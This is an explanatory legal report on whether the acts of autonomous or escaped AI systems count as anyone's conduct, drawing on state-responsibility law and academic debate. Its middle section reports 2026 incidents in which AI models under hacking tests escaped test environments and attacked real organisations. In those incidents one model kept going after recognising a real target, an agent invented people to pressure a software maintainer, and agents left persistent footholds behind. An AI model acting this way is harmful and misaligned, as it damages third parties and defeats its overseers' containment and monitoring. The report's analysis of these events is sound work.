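# Whether the acts of a fully autonomous or escaped AI system are anyone's conduct in law

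## What does it mean to ask whose act an AI system's act is?

To convict someone of a crime or find that a state has broken a treaty, a court needs an act or omission and grounds for treating it as the defendant's. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for linking an act or omission to a particular person, company or state. Attribution is usually easy, because somebody fired the gun, signed the contract or left the gate open. It is harder with AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision, because they can do serious harm that no human chose, ordered or expected.

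Suppose a laboratory gives an AI system a set of test problems to solve on a closed network. The system finds a flaw in the network, reaches the open internet and infers that another company probably holds data that would help. It breaks into that company's servers and copies the data. No one at the laboratory has mentioned the company, and no one is watching. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under test got into the systems of the AI firm Hugging Face in much this way.

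People who ask whose act the break-in was are usually asking three things at once, and the answers can come apart.

Someone who asks whose act it was may want to know whether there was any conduct in law at all. Conduct is an act or omission that the law can treat as someone's doing. A burglar's theft of a company's servers is conduct, while a flood that ruins them is not. The laboratory's system is harder to classify because it picked a target and a method, as a burglar would, but no human being chose them. Besides the break-in, the analysis should cover the laboratory's staff, who set the problems, built the network, missed the flaw and left no one to keep watch. All of that is ordinary human conduct, whether or not the software's acts are conduct too.

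If there was conduct, the next question is attribution, or whose conduct it was. The answer is a legal judgement and need not follow the chain of causes. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, says in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) that attribution to a state depends on criteria set by international law and that a factual link alone is not enough. Specialists in cyberattacks use the word more widely. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, distinguish legal attribution from the forensic work of finding out where an operation came from and from a government's public accusation. The forensic work is better called tracing. Investigators might trace the break-in to the laboratory's computers within an hour without settling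 whose act it was.

Even if the break-in was no one's conduct, someone may still have to answer for the harm. A duty to pay does not always depend on a wrong. A state that takes private property for a public purpose may act lawfully and still owe compensation, an example the International Law Commission gives of duties that fall outside its own project. A defendant may also have to answer for something other than the act that did the damage. When private individuals seize an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible for its own omission if it failed to take the steps needed to protect the building.

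People make bad arguments when they confuse these questions. Someone may have to pay for a break-in even if nobody told the system to commit it, and it may be right to make the laboratory pay even if the break-in was not the laboratory's act.

### Agents, autonomy and escape

The word "agent" makes the confusion worse, because it has three meanings. In computing, an AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, and the term implies no legal status. In international law, a state agent is a person or entity that a state acts through but that is not part of its formal structure, such as a civilian whom an intelligence service sends abroad on a mission. In private law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, called the principal, so a contract the agent signs within that authority binds the principal. An AI agent that books a ministry's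 flights is an agent in the computing sense, but whether it is also one in either legal sense has to be argued separately.

"Autonomous" also has two meanings. Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, explains that in the law on attribution to states, autonomy means independence from the state. If an armed group depends on a foreign government for all its weapons but decides for itself how to use them, its acts are generally its own. Engineers use the word to mean, roughly, that a machine turns inputs into outputs without human intervention. A missile-defence system could be autonomous in this sense and still belong wholly to an army. Antunes doubts that the legal concept fits software, because it developed around territories, companies and armed groups. He also warns that states could deploy "autonomous" systems to avoid responsibility, as they have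 used private military companies.

In this report, a fully autonomous system is an AI system that chooses and carries out its acts without a human directing or able to override each one. Someone may still be able to shut the whole system down. Self-exfiltration occurs when a system copies itself, without permission, to machines outside its developer's control. An escaped system runs where no one who made or deployed it can direct or stop it. The laboratory's system got out of its test network but kept running on the laboratory's own computers, so it had not escaped in this sense.

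### When an act is a state's

States are a useful starting point because their case is the plainest. A state is a legal person, meaning that it can hold rights and duties in law, but it can act only through people. International lawyers have therefore had to set out carefully whose acts count as the state's. The rules they produced are the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. The standard statement of these rules is the Commission's 2001 text, the ILC Articles. The text is not a treaty, but Chen and colleagues find that states, courts and scholars widely accept the attribution rules in Articles 4 to 11 as customary law, which binds states without any signature.

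Under Article 2 of the ILC Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. These tests are independent. Even if the laboratory belonged to a defence ministry and the break-in were attributable to the state, a claimant would still have to name the obligation that the break-in breached. The ILC Articles do not list these obligations, which come from treaties and custom.

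The two-part test has no general requirement of intention, fault or damage, though a reader used to criminal law might expect one. Some obligations include a mental element (genocide requires an intent to destroy a group), but otherwise only the state's act matters. Omissions count in the same way as acts. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines that it knew, or must have known, were in its waters, without needing to find that Albania had laid them.

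Five of the attribution rules matter for AI systems:

- Article 4: whatever an organ of the state does in its official capacity is the state's act, whether the organ is an army, a ministry, a court or a small-town mayor.
- Article 5: the same holds for a body that is not an organ, such as a private security firm guarding a prison, when the state's law has given it public powers and it is using them.
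- Article 7: an organ or empowered body that exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions still commits the state, as long as it is acting in its official capacity.
- Article 8: what private persons do is the state's act if they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11: conduct that was not otherwise the state's becomes its act if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

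Outside these rules and a few rarer ones, a state is not responsible for what private people do, even its own nationals on its own territory. The International Law Commission's reasons for this limit are that it confines responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and that it respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

Articles 7 and 8 would lead to different results for a system that strays from its task. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its officers' conduct even when they disobey orders. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them. Article 8 is stricter, since it requires the state to have directed or controlled the specific operation.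 The commentary excludes conduct that was only incidental to the operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". The result therefore depends largely on whether an AI system resembles a disobedient officer, a hired outsider or a piece of the officer's equipment. The drafters wrote with human beings in mind, and Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that the law of state responsibility does not directly address what conduct is.

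### Matthias's responsibility gap

Philosophers approached the problem differently, starting from individual blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias began with the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.

For ordinary machines, the principle gives clear results. The manufacturer issues a manual describing what the device will do, and by doing so hands control to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one's understanding of candles includes explosions.

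Learning machines upset this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. Matthias argued that the executive's firm cannot fairly blame the manufacturer, since the lift had changed its own parameters after installation and no one could have predicted what it would do that day. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error in its working environment has to make errors. Software agents also act where their creators cannot observe them, and a creator may hear of a fault only long afterwards. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the resulting class of harms, for which no one can properly be held responsible because no one had enough control over what the machine did.

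Matthias thought society then had to choose between giving up such machines and continuing to use them, which would mean living with harms for which no one is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility. He thought giving them up was unrealistic, since tasks such as planetary exploration and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs, and called for changes in moral practice and legislation to deal with the gap.

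The argument is strong where responsibility means blame, but it is harder to apply to law as a whole, and Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. Mexico was responsible for the shooting of Caire even though it did not control the officers in any sense that would satisfy the control principle. Matthias also conceded two points that narrow the gap. A lift company might still be at fault for selling such lifts without proper warnings, which is human conduct at an earlier stage. And where an accident is nobody's fault, societies already spread the cost through taxes and insurance, so the victim can still be compensated. If the control principle is right, the argument does establish that there can be harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. The laboratory's break-in could be one of them even if the system had learned nothing since its release, because choosing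 its own means to a set goal may be enough to make its behaviour unpredictable.

### Three views and five situations

Lawyers who accept that these harms are a problem disagree about what an AI system is in law. On the instrument view, the system is always a tool, so its acts are the user's acts. On the agent view, a court can attribute the system's own acts to the state or person it acts for. On the new-category view, AI systems need a legal status of their own, with or without personhood.

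How well each view works depends on how far the system has departed from anything a person asked it to do, and five situations illustrate different degrees of departure.

1. Directed use. An operator tells the system to break into a named company, and it does.
2. Free action within a set task. An operator tells the system to obtain certain data by any means it can find, and the system chooses the target and the method.
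3. Action beyond the task, on the operator's own machines. This is the laboratory's case: the task did not call for a break-in, but the system ran throughout on computers that the laboratory owned and could have switched off.
4. A self-exfiltrated copy. The system has copied itself to machines that no one gave it, where it goes on acting and the laboratory can no longer direct or stop it.
5. An altered descendant. Copies have made further copies and changed them along the way, until a version turns up that does harm and that investigators cannot trace to any developer or operator.

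Directed use raises little difficulty, since a person chose the act and the software carried it out. In the fourth situation, the developer's only remaining connection to the harm may be how it built and guarded the system beforehand. An untraceable descendant adds a problem of proof to the problem of principle. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has decided many disputes over attribution, held in 1987 that to attribute an act to a state one must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". A claimant who cannot say where the software came from may fail that test even if a government built and released the original.

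## What has happened so far when AI systems acted outside anyone's instructions?

Between July and September 2026, four American AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. Outside researchers reported a milder case involving a Chinese model. In each case, someone was testing how well a model could hack. Developers run such tests before release to learn how much damage a model could do, and they often switch off the filters that would normally restrict it.

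### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected the intruder with its own monitoring, shut it out and told law enforcement. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not say which model was behind them.

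Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were two of its own models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. Staff had given them a test called ExploitGym, which prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They had also trained the prototype to persist with hard tasks and to work alongside other agents. But they meant the test environment to keep the models off the open internet, and no one told the models to leave it or mentioned Hugging Face as a target. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

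It is harder to say that no one could have foreseen trouble. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline:

- Late May: agents in earlier training runs reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the time.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
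- 5 July: after a second alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and added new restrictions.
- 7 July: the hacking tests resumed.
- 8 July: agents reached the public internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 17 July: OpenAI, still unaware of its part in the affair, contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
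- 19 and 20 July: another internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the connection. They told Hugging Face and stopped the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time how much the agents were communicating with one another. A lawyer for OpenAI could fairly argue that nobody expected an attack on Hugging Face, but would find it much harder to argue that nobody knew the models might get past their controls, because staff had dealt with models doing so only days before.

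Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people read it, but the central point is well corroborated. OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

The models ran in OpenAI's research environment, and from there they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and used other people's online accounts to store and relay material. OpenAI could still stop them, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype. The case therefore falls in the third of the five situations, in which a system acts beyond its task while running on the operator's own machines.

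### Tests with a live connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that staff found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

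All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where they could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misconfiguration that neither firm knew about. Anthropic had also not applied the misuse filters and monitoring that it uses on its public models.

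The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, taking credentials and gaining access to a database that held several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in its reasoning, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it later concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped of its own accord when it concluded that the target was real.

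Anthropic's staff stopped all hacking tests on 23 July, the day they found the first suspicious records, and identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had reached two of the victim organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

These cases are closer than OpenAI's to the second situation, free action within a set task. Someone had told the models to break into a company that was supposed to be fictional, and had left the method open. Anthropic relies on that instruction when it says that the models did what the evaluation asked, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But if the models were only carrying out the task, the people who set it are closer in law to the break-in. The Opus 4.7 runs fit this account least well, because the model kept going after recognising a real target. In two of the four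 runs, though, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Irregular was also the tester in Meta's case. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after Mann's story came out on 6 August. A US senator, Blunt Rochester (2026), dated Meta's disclosure to 5 August in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

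Google was the last to disclose. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May, again during a test by Irregular that had left the models connected to the web. They reportedly took no information. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and thought it did not need to make them public. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Like Anthropic's, the Meta and Google cases fall between the second and third situations.

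Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of who told whom about the breaches. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's position that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue and that it told the four companies in late July. (The OpenAI breach is presumably separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, because that intrusion began in OpenAI's own test environment.) Anthropic says it found its incidents itself and notified Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts could be true, but anyone trying to show what a company knew, and when, would need the correspondence.

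### A government's own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so its case is the only one here in which a state body was running the models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended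 every run within an hour of the alert. They have found no resulting harm.

Here the internet connection was deliberate, and so was switching off the developers' filters. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and did not expect them to approach real people. It had not told them not to, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but other agents strayed even with the right instructions. AISI calls the actions unsanctioned, which would place them in the third situation. A critic could argue for the second, since AISI gave the agents a goal, an open connection and no rule against using it this way.

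Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That fits Anthropic, whose staff found the break-ins months later by reading old records. It fits OpenAI less well, because its monitoring raised alerts in June and early July, but staff let the testing continue or resume.

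The Chinese case is the mildest. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reports that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment developed by AISI and reached information outside it. Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported the incident on 6 August, and Moonshot did not immediately comment. The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) contrasts this with the American cases, in which the models also hacked outsiders. Kimi K3 also belongs in the third situation because it exceeded the limits of a test, though there was no obvious victim. Because the model is publicly available, someone with no connection to Moonshot could be running it the next time it does something similar.

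### Whether any model copied itself out

On the evidence in the published accounts, AI systems exceeded their tasks in the incidents of summer 2026, but none exfiltrated itself. The operators could still shut the models down, although many headlines called the events escapes, including ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of its incidents. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion lists stolen credentials, data and source code, but does not describe any model copying out its own weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. AISI says that no agent tried to break out of the sealed environment around its test machines. The Meta and Google disclosures concern intrusions into other companies' systems.

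Some of what the agents made outlasted their runs. They left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that kept fetching new commands. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on an internal server, and used them to regain administrator access. At AISI, later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had created. Switching off a model may therefore not undo everything it started, even if the model never leaves its operator's machines.

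Experiments suggest that self-copying is becoming technically possible. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that models could break into vulnerable test machines and install working copies of an AI model, which could repeat the process. However, the leading closed models copied the weights of an openly available model, not their own. A model cannot normally read its own weights (*Self-Replicating Language Models*, 2026), so it would need access to the file that holds them to copy itself.

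### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

In the United States, members of Congress responded first. Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg in August, questioning Meta's containment, its ability to detect unusual behaviour and its rules for authorising weaker safeguards during tests. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a congressional investigation by mid-September. At a hearing that month, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Hawley that the bureau should go after people who create such models intending to commit a crime. Patel was describing the FBI's priorities, not the limits of criminal law, but that approach would exclude all of these incidents, since there is no sign that anyone built the models for that purpose. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would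 investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. As of 24 September, the FBI had not announced any investigation.

European regulators have a more direct route, because the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, whether an event counts as serious depends on its consequences, and the Commission can enforce the rules against these companies from 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents all happened before that date, though the companies' investigations continued after it.

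By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Next Web, citing Euronews for that news, added that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission may soon have to decide whether it agrees. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

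## Can there be an act of a state if no human being did it?

AISI belongs to a government department, so its ten stray runs raise the question of whether a state acted, which the companies' incidents do not. Suppose an agent in one of those runs had deleted the records of a hospital abroad, and the hospital's government had complained to Britain. British lawyers could have replied that Britain did not attack the hospital, because a state acts only through people and no official chose the hospital or knew that the agent had found it.

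The reply starts from orthodox law, although it sounds like an evasion. Lawyers have debated it mainly in connection with autonomous weapons. The two fullest positions are Boutin's and the answer to it in Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024). Both conclude that a state is responsible for what its AI-driven weapons do, but for different reasons. The difference matters in a case like AISI's, where nobody fired a weapon at anyone.

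### Only people act

In its commentary to Article 2 of the 2001 ILC Articles, the Commission accepted that a state is a real organisation and a legal person, but said it is an "elementary fact that the State cannot act of itself". Any act of a state must therefore involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". The Commission cited a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice that states can act only through their agents and representatives. On this view, the legal question is which people count as acting for the state.

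The commentary to the attribution rules rests on the same assumption. In it, the International Law Commission considered how far attribution could in theory extend, and discussed a rule covering everyone linked to a state by nationality, residence or incorporation. The Commission rejected this rule as too broad, but even it would have covered only human beings, corporations and other collective bodies.

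Much of this thinking came from Roberto Ago, the Commission's Special Rapporteur, who wrote the reports on which it based the attribution rules. In the third report, which Gaeta quotes at length, Ago insisted that the state is a real entity but is physically incapable of conduct, so the law can attribute to it only what individuals or groups do or fail to do. People act, and legal rules count some of their acts as the state's. Ago therefore described attribution as a normative operation with "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". For example, a minister's signature binds a country because a legal rule gives it that effect.

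Ago held that only human conduct can become an act of a state, and that causation does not determine when it does. These ideas are easy to reconcile when people do the damage. When a machine does it, Boutin relies on the need for human conduct and Gaeta on the irrelevance of causation.

### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin notes that the ILC Articles and their commentary refer to human beings, persons, individuals, agents and representatives, and that the groups, corporations and entities they mention consist of people. She concludes that state responsibility requires human conduct, so no state is responsible for a harmful outcome that does not originate in something people did or failed to do.

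More tentatively, Boutin also suggests that attribution depends on a causal link between the human conduct and the breach of international law. On this view, a soldier who sits at a console but has no influence over what the machine does has done nothing that a court could attribute to the state. Some writers see no difficulty, because everything soldiers do on duty is the state's act whether or not they use AI. Boutin replies that this assumes there is some human conduct to attribute, which is the point in doubt. She looks for a person whose action or omission contributed to the breach, whether or not that person was at fault, because the law of state responsibility does not generally require fault. She finds one in three of her four scenarios, either the operator or the officials who decided to use the system, but in the fourth there may be no such person.

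In the simplest case, the operator is in control and can see the target directly, while software helps by recognising objects. The operator's act or omission contributes directly to the result and is the state's conduct in the ordinary way.

Other systems run by themselves once someone has switched them on. An air-defence battery in automatic mode identifies incoming threats and fires at them within set limits. The operator may be able to abort an attack, but has very little time and can see very little of the situation, so Boutin regards the override as meaningless. The relevant human conduct is that of the military or political decision-makers who decided to deploy and activate the battery and set its limits. Their acts are acts of the state.

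Supervision can also be nominal. Suppose a system uses data from many sensors to recommend targets, and an operator approves or rejects each one. The operator formally decides, but the software works at a speed and scale that no one can check, and people in this role tend to follow its recommendations. Boutin would look at how much control the operator really had. If it was substantial, the operator's conduct is enough for attribution. If it was superficial, the conduct of the officials who chose to adopt and deploy the system is a stronger basis, since they were able to ask about its limits and risks beforehand. In both cases the conduct is attributed to the state under Article 4, because the operator and the officials belong to state organs.

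In the remaining, speculative scenario, Boutin imagines future systems that people come to regard as independent and perhaps sentient, and that evolve and behave beyond human control. Their link to any human conduct could be "too vague and weak" to support attribution. She suggests that the state could still be held responsible under Article 8, by treating the system itself as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. She is uneasy about this because it implies that a machine can be an independent agent, and she would prefer an analysis that still includes human beings.

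She concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility. The relevant human conduct has moved from operators to the people who make decisions about the systems. It can also occur earlier, since developing or buying a system is itself conduct of the state. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. A state that skips this review is immediately in breach, even if the weapon has not hurt anyone. Because the breach is an omission by officials, it raises no question about machine conduct.

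Rohit Gupta describes the argument differently in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), saying that Boutin absolves the state of responsibility when the system is fully autonomous. Boutin's article does not support this. She says that the human link may fail in that case, but she proposes Article 8 as a replacement, which a reader may think a poor one, and denies that there is a gap.

### Gaeta's reply

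Gaeta focuses on what military writers call unintended engagements, in which an autonomous weapon strikes people or objects that its user did not mean to strike. Her present-day examples of such weapons are certain loitering munitions, or kamikaze drones, which search out their own targets. She thinks attribution in these cases is easy. Armed forces are organs of the state, and Article 4 makes their attacks the state's acts, whichever weapon they choose. Under the laws of war, Article 91 of the same Protocol also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. Some commentators read that as covering even what soldiers do in a private capacity.

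Gaeta makes two arguments against Boutin. The historical one is that Ago denied that attribution had anything to do with natural causality, and the Commission followed him. Gaeta says attribution under the ILC Articles depends on whether the person was performing a function of the state, not on whether that person caused the breach.

Gaeta also argues that Boutin's test is inconsistent. Boutin finds a sufficient causal link in the decision to use the air-defence battery and, where supervision is superficial, in the decision to use the software that recommends targets. But somebody also decided to use the fully independent system, and Gaeta sees no reason why that decision should not be enough too. If such a loose link is enough, it will exist whenever a person acts for the state, and requiring it achieves nothing.

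This is a good argument, though Boutin has a possible answer. The officials who activate an air-defence battery also set the limits within which it can fire, and she counts that as part of their contribution. Nobody has set the limits of a system that has evolved beyond human control, so the original decision explains much less of what it does. One can distinguish the two cases on that basis, although the line will be blurred because a learning system may exceed its limits gradually.

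Gaeta and Boutin are also discussing somewhat different machines. Gaeta restates the speculative scenario as the use of a weapon that can operate without any possibility of the operator intervening. That is very close to Boutin's air-defence battery, which she says can operate fully autonomously once activated and for which she holds the state responsible. Boutin kept that scenario for a system that people would regard as an independent being. The two agree on the result for the loitering munitions in use today.

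Gaeta's position depends on the instrument view. However advanced these systems are, she writes, they remain tools of the user, and the law of war treats them as means of warfare. She adds that the rules on unlawful attacks bind the parties to a conflict directly. A state must not attack civilians, whatever means it uses, and this rule applies whether or not an individual is found to have broken it.

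Other rules attach a duty to a human role, and her example is rescue at sea. The Law of the Sea Convention obliges states to require the master of a ship to help people in distress. Lawyers disagree about whether that duty applies to an autonomous ship with no master on board. If it does not, the absence of a human being makes a legal difference only because the drafters tied the duty to the master, not because of the rules on attribution.

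### What Gupta finds missing in both

Gupta sides with Gaeta on causation, which he calls irrelevant to state responsibility, but thinks neither author has dealt with a more basic difficulty, which is that the attribution rules reach, at most, the human who deploys, uses or controls the AI system. Article 7 does not help, because it covers a commander who exceeds authority but not a machine that does. Gupta therefore sympathizes with Boutin's difficulty with fully autonomous systems, which behave in humanlike ways but are not human. He would rely instead on states' duties to prevent harm, although he admits that a state might escape responsibility under those duties by showing that it had done its best.

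The objection works only if the machine's behaviour is separate conduct that must itself be attributed to the state, and Gaeta denies that it is. When a shell falls short and hits a village, nobody asks whether Article 7 covers the shell. The gunners fired it, their conduct is the state's, and the hit on the village is a result of that conduct. If an autonomous weapon is the same sort of thing as a shell, the commander is the only actor and the gap Gupta describes does not exist.

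If an autonomous weapon is a different sort of thing from a shell, Gupta is right that the text of the ILC Articles has nothing to offer. A shell does not choose its target the way a soldier does, so a system that chooses a target nobody contemplated is at least awkward to describe as a projectile. The argument over attribution is at bottom about whether that description fits. The commentary does not settle this, because the drafters never had to ask whether something that was neither a person nor a group could act.

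### From the strike to the launch

Gaeta keeps Ago's requirement that a person must act, and treats launching the system as that act. Her conclusion applies where the conduct of the people who deployed the system is attributable to the state.

Several writers in 2026 take the same approach. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, considers it fairly plain that hostilities a state's armed forces conduct with the aid of AI are attributable to the state under Article 4. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, apply the point to cyber operations. They argue that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action, because responsibility attaches to the decision to authorise it. They warn against relying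 on Article 8, because it was written for actors outside the state and requires a demanding test of control that a claimant need not meet when the actor is the state's own organ.

Zigane's discussion of armed groups illustrates how demanding that test is. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. Where a group uses AI, human control over its weapons may be weak and the software opaque, so Zigane thinks such direction would be extremely difficult to prove. She prefers the looser test of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which requires only that the state had a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. Gaeta's reliance on the launch avoids this difficulty because the person launching the weapon is a soldier.

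The idea that a state's conduct can occur well before the harm is old. The commentary in the United Nations draft mentions the Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines, which go off when a ship touches them. If a neutral state lays such mines off its coast without notifying the other parties, it is responsible for that combination of action and omission, even though nobody chooses which ship is hit. The Commission also noted that at least as many cases are based on omissions as on positive acts. Much of what people at AISI and the companies did wrong in the summer of 2026, if they did anything wrong, would be omissions.

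Treating the launch as the human act creates a problem of evidence, however, because it may be unclear who launched a system on a network, whereas it is usually clear who sent a drone onto a battlefield. Malik and colleagues look for a record showing which unit or commander authorised a system, and find that none has become public for Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that targeted industrial equipment in Iran. Article 4 does not itself require such a record. It would be enough to show that some organ of the state was responsible for the launch, but a claimant must show at least that. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, advises that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough evidence on its own.

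The question is harder when the launch was not an attack. A soldier who releases a loitering munition is attacking someone, and the laws of war regulate that attack even if the munition strays. AISI's staff were running a test. Under Article 4, everything they did to set it up and start it is British conduct. But one of the agents tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project, and it is not obvious that Britain thereby tried to do so, because no official had set out to do anything to any outsider.

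The government complaining about its hospital could argue in two ways. It could say that the deletion was the outcome of the test and therefore the act of the people who ran it. Or it could say that the wrong was an omission, because the staff failed to contain the agents or monitor them closely enough. Both arguments require a connection between what the staff did or failed to do and what happened at the hospital. Gaeta rejects a causal test for attribution, but a tribunal would still have to examine this connection at some point.

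### Where causation comes back

The debate tends to merge two separate questions. The first is whether a person acted for the state, such as whether this official was acting for Britain. The second is whether the person's conduct led to the harmful event, such as whether running the test led to the deletion. Ago's remarks about causality concerned the first question. They do not imply that a state is responsible for events unconnected with anything its people did.

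The commentary is consistent with this reading. The Commission called attribution a normative operation and wrote in the same paragraph that the crucial thing is for an event to be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. It did not define the phrase. This wording counts against Gaeta's view if she means that no link between conduct and event is needed. It only partly supports Boutin's, because it requires a connection without calling it causal and does not suggest that conduct ceases to exist when the connection is weak. An operator who watches a screen and does nothing has still engaged in conduct, by omission, even if the omission made no difference.

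Gaeta does leave room for causation later in the analysis. She accepts in a footnote that a particular rule may require a causal link between an act and the damage, and that the claimant must then prove that link to prove the breach. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, builds an account on this point. Buchan argues that lawyers should first ask whether an organ of the state acted, which it did if the armed forces or an intelligence agency deployed the system. They should then ask what the deployment caused, and the rule allegedly broken determines how strong the causal link must be.

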